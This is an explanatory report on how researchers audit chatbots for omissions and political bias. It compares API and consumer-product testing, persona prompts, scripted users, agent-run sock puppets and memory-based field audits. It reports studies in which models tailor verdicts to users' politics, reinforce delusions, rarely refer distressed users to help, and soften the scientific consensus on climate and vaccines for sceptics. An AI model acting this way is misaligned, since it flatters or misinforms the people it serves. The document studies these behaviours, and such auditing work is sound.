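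Brookings points out that the order defines ideological bias broadly, with examples such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". American conservatives associate all three with the left. An auditor who built a test only from the order's examples could catch a model that volunteers left-wing concepts, but would miss one that leaves out the left's arguments about the death penalty. Testing for bias in both directions would require matched questions from each side, as in Anthropic's pairs, and scorers whom both sides accept.

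## Does testing a model through its API show what users see?

Auditors often send their questions through a model's API, the interface for developers, because a short program can collect thousands of answers overnight. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. Most people use the consumer product, which adds several layers around the model. Any of these layers could cause an answer about the congestion charge to omit the ring road.

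| Layer | How it could cause the omission | Present in a plain API request? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training data says little about diverted traffic, or raters preferred upbeat answers | Yes |
| Routing | The product sends simple-looking questions to a smaller model that knows less | Usually not |
| Hidden instructions | The company asks for short answers | No |
| Retrieval | The search tool fetches the city's press release but not its full review | Only if the developer turns search on |
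| Memory | A note that the user supports the charge discourages objections to it | No |
| Safety filters | A filter wrongly flags a passage about the poorer districts as abusive and removes it | Partly |
| Display | The app lists the only source on the ring road in a panel that few users open | No |

An API audit can therefore miss an omission that users encounter, or report one that the product corrects.

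### Nine benchmarks through both routes

The largest comparison of API and chatbot-interface testing is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested seven systems from 6 March to 24 May 2026: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and the other three covered social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy.

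The researchers submitted each question through both the browser and the API in five separate runs. To guard against updates, the software waited until every browser session and API request was ready, then submitted them all within seconds of each other. Each run used new browser profiles, and each question started a new chat. The researchers switched off memory and, where possible, web search. Gemini's search could not be switched off, so on both routes they asked it not to search.

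Models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the chat product (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems had higher average scores through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The sycophancy test raised the average gap considerably, since its gap was about 12 points and the other eight benchmarks averaged about 2.4. The product sometimes scored higher on individual benchmarks. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher on social bias in ChatGPT than through the API.

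Answers were also less consistent in the products than through the API. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of a question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the products. The rate of disagreement was therefore 3.1% through the API and 5.2% in the products.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the products. For five systems, they added publicly circulating copies of the companies' hidden instructions. This lowered the API's consistency nearly to the level of the products, but the average gap in accuracy, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. In some cases the copied instructions widened the gap. On a sentence-completion benchmark, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% in ChatGPT and 88.3% through the API, but 63.0% through the API with the copied instructions. Varying the temperature and the amount of reasoning didn't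 account for the gap either. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could still contribute to the gap.

These were general benchmarks, mostly with one correct answer per question, and none measured omission. A model could get every question right on both routes and still mention the ring road on only one, so the 3.4 points can't be converted into an expected difference in omission rates. It is reasonable to infer that the surrounding layers, or an undisclosed difference in the model itself, can change answers even with memory and search switched off. An auditor who wants to describe a product should measure the noise floor in that product, because the API's is likely to be too low.

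API comparisons between chatbots may not hold in their apps either. On social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but worse in ChatGPT (90.8% vs. 93.9%).

### What the answers contain

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, came closer to measuring omission. In April 2026 they asked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking 50 patients' questions, three times through the API and three times in ChatGPT. They then used a language model to list the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what the patient had mentioned.

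For GPT-5.3, the average Jaccard index for these clinical concepts was 0.653 between two answers from the same route and 0.615 between two answers from different routes. Converted to distances, the noise floor was 0.347 and the excess difference only 0.038. Two ChatGPT users would therefore get lists of concepts that differ from each other almost as much as they differ from an API user's list.

For both models, the longer answers named more new concepts. GPT-5.3's answers were longer in ChatGPT than through the API (377 words against 268) and named more new concepts (6.7 against 5.9). GPT-5.4's answers, not counting a short preamble, were shorter in ChatGPT (380 words against 425) and named fewer (6.7 against 7.4). Pu and colleagues had no reference list of vital points, so their figures don't show whether the answers from either route left out anything a patient needed.

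The route mattered more for sources. With search on, the webpages cited by two GPT-5.4 answers had an average Jaccard index of 0.175 when the answers came from the same route and 0.109 when they came from different routes. An audit of citations through the API is therefore a poor guide to the citations users see.

### Conversations about delusions

Whether a chatbot suggests getting help can also differ between the API and the chat interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* by running ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both in ChatGPT and through the API. They tried each of 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience in all four setups, which produced 56 conversations. A third model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones,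 such as referring the user to outside support.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT product, and it referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. An auditor who tested only the API would have reported that ChatGPT-4o almost never told people in distress where to get help. This serious omission was much less common in ChatGPT itself.

For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, with somewhat more harmful behaviour in the product than through the API. In the product, ChatGPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour was three times that of ChatGPT-5. Through the API, it must have been about six or more times as high, so an API audit would have correctly found an improvement but greatly exaggerated it.

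With only 14 conversations per condition, the exact ratios are uncertain. The graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same with either grader alone or with GPT-5 as the judge. The simulated user also responded to each chatbot reply, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. The API requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, which may have added further differences. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

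### Can an auditor correct for the gap?

The evidence suggests that products don't all differ from their APIs in the same way, so auditors can't simply adjust their API results. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one test, they described a quarrel from each party's point of view and counted how often the model told both parties that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of cases through the API but in only 43.0% in its product. ChatGPT did it 24.2 percentage points more often in its product than through the API.

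Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT 5.3 Instant, with 100 quarrels instead of 1,000, and found the behavior about 3 points less common in ChatGPT than through the API. Chance can't explain the difference between this result (−3) and the other study's (+24). One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues used business accounts, and the studies may also have differed in wording and dates. A correction calculated in one study could therefore have made another study's results less accurate.

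Newer models also answer differently through the API than in the products. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and found that the API answers indicated less hostility.

### Tracing an omission to a layer

An auditor can narrow down the cause of an omission by changing one layer at a time. Suppose the auditor asks 100 times in each of four set-ups whether the congestion charge has worked.

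| Set-up | Answers that mention the ring road |
|---|---|
| Product, search on | 20% |
| Product, search off | 23% |
| API, no added instructions | 61% |
| API, with an instruction to use at most 100 words | 26% |

Search makes little difference in the product, so retrieval is probably not the cause. The model often mentions the ring road when queried through the API, so it has the information. An instruction to be brief is enough to remove the mention, so a similar hidden instruction in the product is a plausible explanation. The auditor can further test this by comparing answer lengths, because brevity can't be the reason if the product's answers are as long as API answers given without that instruction.

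A layer may not have the same effect on both routes, however. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and in ChatGPT, each with and without search. These are their accuracy results for SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety:

| Route | Search off | Search on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
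| API | 88.5% | 80.6% | −7.9 points |
| ChatGPT | 85.9% | 84.4% | −1.5 points |

Someone who tested only the API would have concluded that search did serious damage, but in ChatGPT the loss was small. The two versions of search also retrieved different material. Only 4% of the webpages cited for a question appeared in both, though repeated answers from either version would have differed too. ChatGPT's collapsible side panel listed further sources that the API did not return. A point supported only by those sources could be missing from the answer text, but users could reach it with one click.

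Safety filters are harder to isolate. If an API lets developers adjust its filter, an auditor can ask the same questions at the strictest and loosest settings. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) instead combined OpenAI's separate moderation service with its model at the time, first GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. This can only approximate the moderation that ChatGPT users experience, because outsiders can't check how ChatGPT itself combines the two.

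For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, through both the product and the API. They concluded that the products moderate answers more, but their human coding gives this little support. The coders judged Gemini's product answer more moderated in six cases and its API answer more moderated in four. For ChatGPT, the coders' figures were three and one, while Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an LLM judge, reported 78 and 5. The gap therefore depends mostly on who decides what counts as moderation. ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long in the product, and a judge might mistake added context and caveats for moderation.

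Open-weight models allow the clearest test because anyone can download them and run them without the company's instructions or filters. An auditor could ask a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 about the four topics for which Qiu and colleagues got an error message through the API. If the copy answered, the block would be in DeepSeek's hosted service. If it also avoided the subject, training alone would be enough to cause the omission. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release those products' models, so auditors can't test them this way.

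### Where black-box access stops

Grok 4's ratings of one claim changed on its website while the average through its API stayed the same. Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that mainstream biology rejects, that migration threatens the genetic interests of ethnic groups. Around the end of October 2025, Grok 4's website gave ratings from 10 to 92, averaging 33. About a week later, it gave ratings of 70 to 75. The API average remained at 24.8.

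Since only the website changed, the cause must be something the API didn't share. On 7 November Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's hidden instructions, and such an update would explain the shift. But the website might instead have started sending questions to another version, Grok 4 Fast, which gave an average rating of 70 through the API later that month. An outsider can't tell which happened.

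The same study found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on its website but rated it 25 out of 100 in all 20 attempts through the API. An audit that used only the API would have missed these refusals.

Wang and colleagues also could not confirm that the app and the API used the same model. They matched each product to the closest API model that the company documents. If a company runs a cheaper version in its app under the same name, part of the 3.4-point gap comes from the difference between the models, not from the layers around them.

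### Practical limits on testing products

Collecting answers from a product takes far longer than through an API. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At 150 queries every three hours, collecting the 608 answers that a comparison of two cities might need would take about 12 hours. Röttger and colleagues had each model write 1.06 million texts about neutrally worded issues, which would take nearly two and a half years to collect at that pace.

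Websites also try to detect automated visitors. Lipphardt and colleagues could not get their browser software to submit queries, so they entered all of them by hand. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy and paste 20 turns per conversation. Encarnación and colleagues did automate ChatGPT, using staggered sessions and changing internet addresses. But addresses that appear to be in different places may change what a search tool retrieves.

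A company's terms of service may forbid automated use, even for research. An auditor who breaks them risks losing the accounts or facing a legal claim, and other researchers may not be able to repeat the work. Wang and colleagues published their software with guidance on limiting how fast queries are sent and on complying with the law and companies' terms.

Products can also change before an auditor finishes. When Pu and colleagues wanted to add ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in August 2026, only one of their two models was still available in ChatGPT. The health version also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about somebody else's health.

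### The case for API audits

Testing through an API makes large samples affordable. It also lets the auditor leave out hidden instructions, supply the same three news articles to every model, or change a single sentence and attribute the result to that change. Audits of the product itself seldom allow this much control. API results also matter in themselves, because other companies build their services on APIs.

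Repeatability depends on which API model the auditor chooses. Some models have a date in their name and are meant to stay fixed, while others have names ending in "latest" and change with the product. Kirgis and colleagues used the second kind. Their API test of ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 found more helpful than harmful behaviour, whereas an earlier test in August had found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. A dated version would have been easier to retest but might no longer have matched what ChatGPT users were getting.

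The best route depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| People who ask this chatbot about the charge seldom learn about the ring road | The product, with ordinary settings |
| The model leaves out the ring road even without the company's instructions or search | The API, or a downloaded copy if one exists |
| Search or an instruction to be brief contributes to the omission | Both routes, changing one layer at a time |
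| A new version of the model omits more than the old one | Dated API versions |
| Users' answers became less complete after a certain day | The product, sampled before and after |

An auditor who lacks the resources for a full product audit can run the main comparison through the API and repeat a random selection of the questions in the product. The selection has to be random because some of the differences between the two cities may be large by chance. If the auditor rechecked only the questions with the largest differences, those differences would tend to shrink in the product even if the API and the product behaved identically.

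## How do audits test whether answers depend on who is asking?

A chatbot with memory may answer the same question differently depending on a user's past conversations, and an auditor who asks from a new account will not see those differences. Suppose two residents ask whether the congestion charge has worked. One has spent months using the chatbot to draft leaflets for a cycling group, and the other has used it to work out the cost of driving to a night shift. The model may receive notes from those conversations along with the question, so the cyclist may read mostly about cleaner air and the driver mostly about the ring road.

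Auditors have tested for this kind of personalization in four ways, which trade control against realism.

| Design | What the chatbot has to go on | What the auditor controls | Main departure from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | A sentence stating who is asking | Everything before the answer | Few people introduce themselves by party |
| Scripted user | Opinions voiced over several messages | The user's messages, but not the replies | The user never departs from the script |
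| Sock puppet | A history that the auditor has built up | The account's details and behaviour | Weeks of invented activity stand in for years of real use |
| Real account | The person's own past conversations | The questions and the memory setting | The researchers write the questions |

### One sentence about the asker

The simplest test adds a persona prompt to a question and changes nothing else. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used this test on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API service in April 2026. The study collected 30,990 responses to multiple-choice questions from two political quizzes and a series of Pew surveys.

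Pew recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered the survey questions, so a model's answers can be compared with each party's. If a model picks strong support on a question with four options, from strong support to strong opposition, its distance from Democrats is the average number of steps between its option and theirs, divided by three, the largest number possible. If 50% of Democrats chose the first option, 30% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth, the distance is (0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 3 = 0.25. If Republicans answered with the same percentages in reverse order, the distance from them is 0.75, so the model is closer to Democrats on that question.

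Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models on the 500 questions that divided the parties most. Without a persona prompt, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. The same sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one.

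The direction of this result is more reliable than the ratio. The conservative shift is only about three times the progressive one when measured in percentage points. When the researchers averaged four answers per question, the progressive sentence's effect on the distance from Democrats disappeared, so the ratio has no meaningful value.

A model could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Two other persona prompts avoid this ambiguity by introducing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. These prompts produced the same lopsided pattern on a smaller scale. Role-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may account for a good part of the 28 to 62 points.

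### Do models answer an imagined researcher?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models' usual left lean is partly a response to the asker. A bare multiple-choice question about politics looks like part of a survey or an audit, which suggests that the asker is an academic, and many people think of academics as left-leaning. On this account, the model adapts its answer to a left-leaning academic even when the prompt doesn't identify the asker, so adding that the asker is progressive changes the answer little.

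Auditors asked models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", using the 30 most partisan questions. With no persona prompt, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the prompt described a progressive asker and 19% when it described a conservative one. The auditors also asked the models to describe the likely asker. In 94% of 353 descriptions, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and in most they gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

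A simpler explanation is that the answers already leaned so far left that they had little room to move further. The midpoints of the reported ranges allow a rough check. The progressive sentence raised the share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 15.5 of the 26.5 points available, or 58%. The conservative sentence lowered it from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 45 of the 73.5 points available, or 61%. Relative to the room they had, the models moved about equally far in both directions.

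The further left a model started, the further right it tended to move for the conservative asker (correlation 0.80). This is evidence against the idea that models resist conservative users, but Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a ceiling would produce the same pattern. A model that starts further left must move further to reach any given point on the right. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

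Two of their own results fit poorly with the idea that the models lean left mostly because they imagine a left-leaning academic is asking. When the models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the centre. The researchers also tried askers who said they were an ordinary American answering a survey or a retiree filling in one that came in the mail. If the imagined academic had caused most of the lean, these askers should have removed much of it, but they moved the answers only about 7% as far to the right as the conservative Republican did. The 75% figure also has another possible explanation, since a model that treats an option as correct may well report that the asker wants to hear it.

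There is strong evidence that stating an identity changes multiple-choice answers, but only weak evidence that an imagined auditor explains the models' default lean. An audit that uses a single prompt therefore provides little evidence about the answers a declared conservative would get. The experiment also can't show what a written answer would leave out, because the models only had to choose a letter.

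### Opinions revealed over a conversation

People seldom start a conversation by stating their party, but they do reveal their opinions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users who reveal theirs gradually. In July 2026 he ran 7,500 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, using APIs for the first three and local copies of the others.

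In the abortion conversations, the user spends seven messages greeting the chatbot, explaining why the subject is on their mind, stating a view, reacting to the replies, summing up and saying thanks. The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and twice requests a direct answer. The scripts differ only in the user's views, which have five levels from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A sixth version starts with the question. Timoneda ran every version 50 times on each system, and used similar scripts for Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

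GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then served as LLM judges, separating the answers that took a position from those that didn't and scoring the positions from 0 to 10. For abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

Timoneda counts every answer that takes no position as a refusal, whether it openly declines the question or sets out both sides fully. Many readers would prefer a full account of both sides to a verdict, so a high refusal rate by this measure is not a fault in itself. It becomes a concern if a user's politics determine whether they get a verdict.

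### Why auditors can't just drop refusals

Many audits average only the answers that take a position, which can make a chatbot seem to change its stance when it hasn't. Suppose that if a chatbot always had to give a verdict on the congestion charge, half its answers would score 3 out of 10 for support and half would score 7, whether the user was a supporter or an opponent. Each group's average would be 5. Now suppose the chatbot can decline to answer, and does so for 80% of the opponents who would have got a 7 but for nobody else. Of 100 opponents, 50 get a 3, 10 get a 7 and 40 get no verdict, so the 60 verdicts average 3.67. An auditor who dropped the refusals would conclude that the chatbot shifts its view by 1.33 points to suit opponents, when it has only withheld answers they would have disliked.

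Scoring each refusal as a neutral 5 has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a real shift. In Timoneda's data, DeepSeek's stance on abortion moved 1.53 points for each step in the user's views, but 0.36 points when refusals were scored as 5.

Timoneda therefore also reports a range, using a method that the economist David Lee developed for studies of wages. It assumes that changing the user's identity either only adds answers or only removes them. In the example, all the supporters got a verdict but only 60% of the opponents did, so 40 of the supporters' answers have no counterpart. Discarding the 40 highest leaves the supporters with an average of 3.67, and discarding the 40 lowest instead leaves 6.33. The opponents' average is 3.67, so for people who would have got a verdict under either identity, the gap between supporters and opponents is between 3.67 − 3.67 = 0 and 6.33 − 3.67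 = 2.67. This range includes zero, so the auditor has no grounds for claiming a shift in stance.

### Who got a verdict on abortion

The last column of the table gives this range for the gap in stance between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. A positive number means each group got answers closer to its own view.

| System | Verdicts for strongly conservative users | Verdicts for strongly liberal users | Gap in stance |
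|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | −0.4 to 4.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 3.3 to 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 7.8 to 8.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | None measurable |

GPT-5.5 gave nearly everyone a verdict. Its verdicts averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, which matched their views, and 4.8 for strongly conservative users, which was a compromise. DeepSeek rarely gave a verdict, but the ones it gave strongly conservative users were close to a total ban. Grok's verdicts favoured restrictions on average and were strictest for strongly conservative users.

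Claude gave strongly conservative users a verdict about seven times as often as strongly liberal users, but it gave the liberal users so few verdicts that the uncertainty range for the gap includes zero. If refusals had been scored as 5, its answers would have looked almost perfectly even-handed.

A chatbot may also reveal a lean before the user asks a question. In an unplanned analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to the user's opening statements. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. A user who then got a balanced summary had already read several turns of agreement, which an audit that scored only the summary would miss.

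In the pizza conversations, every system moved towards the user's taste, including Gemma, which never gave a verdict on abortion. Systems that hold back on abortion are therefore capable of following the user. The pattern on one political topic also does not predict the pattern on another. On Catalan independence, Claude gave almost nobody a verdict, while Grok gave one in 56% of its answers to people strongly in favour of staying in Spain and in 5% of its answers to people strongly in favour of leaving.

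Timoneda also had the users in the abortion conversations ask whether people should have free access to guns, which they had not previously mentioned. When Grok took a position, it answered with a bare "Yes" 35% of the time with strong opponents of abortion and never with supporters of abortion rights. The size of this effect depends on which judge scores the answers, because Claude Opus 4.8 gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score. The users also asked about guns just after asking the system to guess their politics, which probably made a spillover more likely than in ordinary use.

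### Climate change and vaccine safety

Abortion is largely a dispute about values, so answers can differ between users without being false. On climate change, Timoneda used a score of 10 for the scientific consensus, and an answer that moves away from it to suit a sceptic misinforms them. For GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average answers to strong sceptics and to people who fully accepted the evidence differed by less than 0.2 points.

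Grok averaged 6.8 for strong sceptics and 8.4 for people who fully accepted the evidence. Most of its answers to sceptics acknowledged that humans cause climate change but played down the severity. It called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated in 22% of its answers to one sceptical group and 31% to the other. Sceptical opinions may not explain the whole drop, because Grok's first answers averaged 9.6 without the opening chat, which is also higher than the 8.4 for people who accepted the evidence. Something about the longer conversation seems to have lowered the score for everyone.

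When Gemma's climate answers gave a position, it was close to the consensus, but only 52–58% of its answers to sceptics gave one, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else. If an auditor excluded the refusals, Gemma would look nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, even though sceptics were the least likely to get a clear statement of the evidence.

Timoneda found similar results in a separate set of conversations about vaccine safety. GPT-5.5, Claude and Mistral stayed near the consensus for users of every opinion. Gemma took no position in 47% of its answers to strong sceptics. Grok averaged 7.0 without any opening chat, 5.2 for strong sceptics and 3.7 for moderate ones, so an audit that tested only the most extreme users would have missed its worst answers. Only GPT-5.5 scored the vaccine conversations, so these scores are less certain than those for climate change.

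The study also revealed a problem with using LLM judges on conversations. When users pressed for a direct answer on whether the Nazis were evil, most systems replied with the single word "Yes". The judges received each answer without the question. One judge often gave a bare "Yes" a 5 and the other gave it a 0, which made Gemma and Grok appear to soften under pressure. When Timoneda rescored the short answers in context, the softening disappeared. Showing a judge the whole conversation would create another problem by exposing it to the user's politics. Showing it only the final question with the answer would avoid both problems.

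### Sock puppets run by AI agents

Timoneda's systems had no information about the user beyond the current conversation. To test memory across conversations, an auditor needs accounts with a history of activity. Older sock puppet accounts built that history by following a fixed list of actions. Language models can now make such accounts behave less mechanically.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) audited the social network X rather than a chatbot. The study ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024. Its 14 personas combined census demographics with political types from a Pew survey. Each account browsed in eight sessions of about ten minutes a day. For every post, GPT-4o read the persona and the text, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts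 saw more than 200,000 posts.

The design separates what users do from who they appear to be, which vary together among human volunteers. Morosini and colleagues gave each persona 80 accounts that followed the same instructions. Twenty kept the persona's original details, and three other groups of 20 changed only the apparent age, gender or location. If π stands for the fixed behaviour, *s*₀ and *s*₁ for two displayed ages, and *Y* for an outcome such as the share of right-leaning posts, the effect of age is

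E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

Averaged over all personas, age, gender and location made little difference. Two of 18 tests were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within individual personas, however, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and their directions varied. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but it illustrates how an average can hide personalization. If a chatbot mentioned the ring road more often to young drivers and less often to old ones, an audit that pooled the two groups might find no difference.

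A chatbot account needs a different kind of history, made of conversations instead of likes and follows. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Zannettou (2026) analysed 2,050 entries in the ChatGPT memories of 80 real users, about 26 each. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and about half contained psychological insights about the user. An auditor therefore can't just write "supports the congestion charge" into an account and assume that it resembles a real supporter's.

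1. Write two personas that differ in one respect, such as how they travel to work.
2. Have an AI agent hold ordinary conversations as each persona over several weeks, on the same schedule. Most should concern recipes, emails and the like, with the difference showing only in passing.
3. Read the stored memories, where the product displays them, to check that the difference is there and that no others have crept in.
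4. Run many accounts for each persona. The chatbot's replies vary, so accounts with identical instructions will still end up with different histories.
5. Ask the contested questions last and in random order, since each one may enter the memory and affect the next answer.

The fourth step takes the most resources. Answers from the same account resemble each other, as do repeated answers to the same question, so adding accounts provides more information than collecting more answers from each account.

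To keep such accounts active on X, the researchers matched each account's internet address to its supposed location, added pauses between actions and automated the email checks that followed temporary locks. They also warn that a platform may weigh the profile details of a new account differently from those of an established one. A chatbot could likewise treat a user differently when it has three weeks of memories about them rather than three years.

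### ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a field audit of 160 US ChatGPT users from 31 October to 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections. These users already had a history, so the researchers did not have to invent one. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

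Participants told the researchers about their politics, and the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two of the questions were how the tariffs had affected the country and whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer's slant from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told whether memory had been on.

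The difference in slant between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. Because this baseline uses only answers without memory, the figure would also rise if memory made answers more erratic without tilting them. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, a consistent shift that more erratic answers would not by themselves produce.

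This effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. The researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.10 is about 0.08 points. The average would shift that much if one answer in twelve moved one point towards the user and the rest stayed the same. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random answer with memory would favour the user's side more than a random answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers report only that its *p*-value is below 0.05, and if it is just below, the true shift could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

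A small average shift could still hide larger shifts for some people. Someone who argues with ChatGPT about politics every evening gives it much more information about their views than someone who only asks for recipes. To find out whether such people get more slanted answers, the researchers would have to compare participants by the content of their chat histories, which requires a larger sample.

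Persona prompts seemed to have a much larger effect than real conversation history, though the results are in different units and can't be compared directly. One persona sentence turned six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones, whereas months of real conversation barely changed ChatGPT's written answers. The sentence was explicit, and the models had to pick an option. In the field audit, any political signal was scattered among other memories, and ChatGPT could write at length about both candidates. Persona prompts are a good way to test whether a model can follow the user's politics, but a poor way to estimate how much it does so in daily use.

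The slant was also hard to see. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. They infer that the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. This is plausible, but they ruled out other explanations and did not measure emphasis. A reference list for each race would test this directly by showing whether ChatGPT left out points on tariffs for a Democrat that it included for a Republican. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the audit's further findings that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. In a 300-word answer, 3% is nine words, enough to state one finding about a policy but not one side's whole case.

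Memory is also only one source of personalization. The researchers note that even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and data about their use of the product. If ChatGPT adapts its answers to any of these, it does so with memory on or off, so comparing the two settings would not reveal it.

### Consent, privacy and who takes part

Real accounts, unlike sock puppets, may hold years of private information. In Zannettou's sample, 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it. An answer that draws on these memories can repeat a diagnosis or an employer's name even when the question was about tariffs. The Princeton audit had approval from the university's ethics board. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed sensitive details that remained.

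These protections limit what an audit can measure. People are most likely to hide passages that mention their own lives, which are also the most personalized. If memory slanted those passages more than the rest, the judges would have underestimated the effect. If auditors protect privacy by not examining the stored memories, they also can't tell which memories caused a shift.

Before participants consent, researchers also have to tell them how the audit could affect their accounts. ChatGPT creates most memories without being asked, so a burst of questions about a Senate race could leave a note that the user follows politics closely, and that note could influence later answers. The researchers should help participants delete any such notes afterwards.

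People who let researchers run software in their ChatGPT accounts are not typical users. Those with the most private histories have the most reason to refuse, and people who distrust universities may also refuse, which could leave out more of one party than the other. Because each participant received answers under both settings, self-selection can't explain the difference between the settings. But self-selection limits how far the 0.10 applies to other people, as does the choice of five states with close races, studied in the final days of a campaign.

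## Do answers differ by language, country and date?

Two residents with the same politics and no chat history may get different accounts of the congestion charge if one asks in English and the other in Turkish, or one in March and the other in June. An auditor can measure these differences by comparative sampling, varying the language or the date, but finding their cause is harder.

In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh tested Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 and reported that it refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so the figures are out of date.

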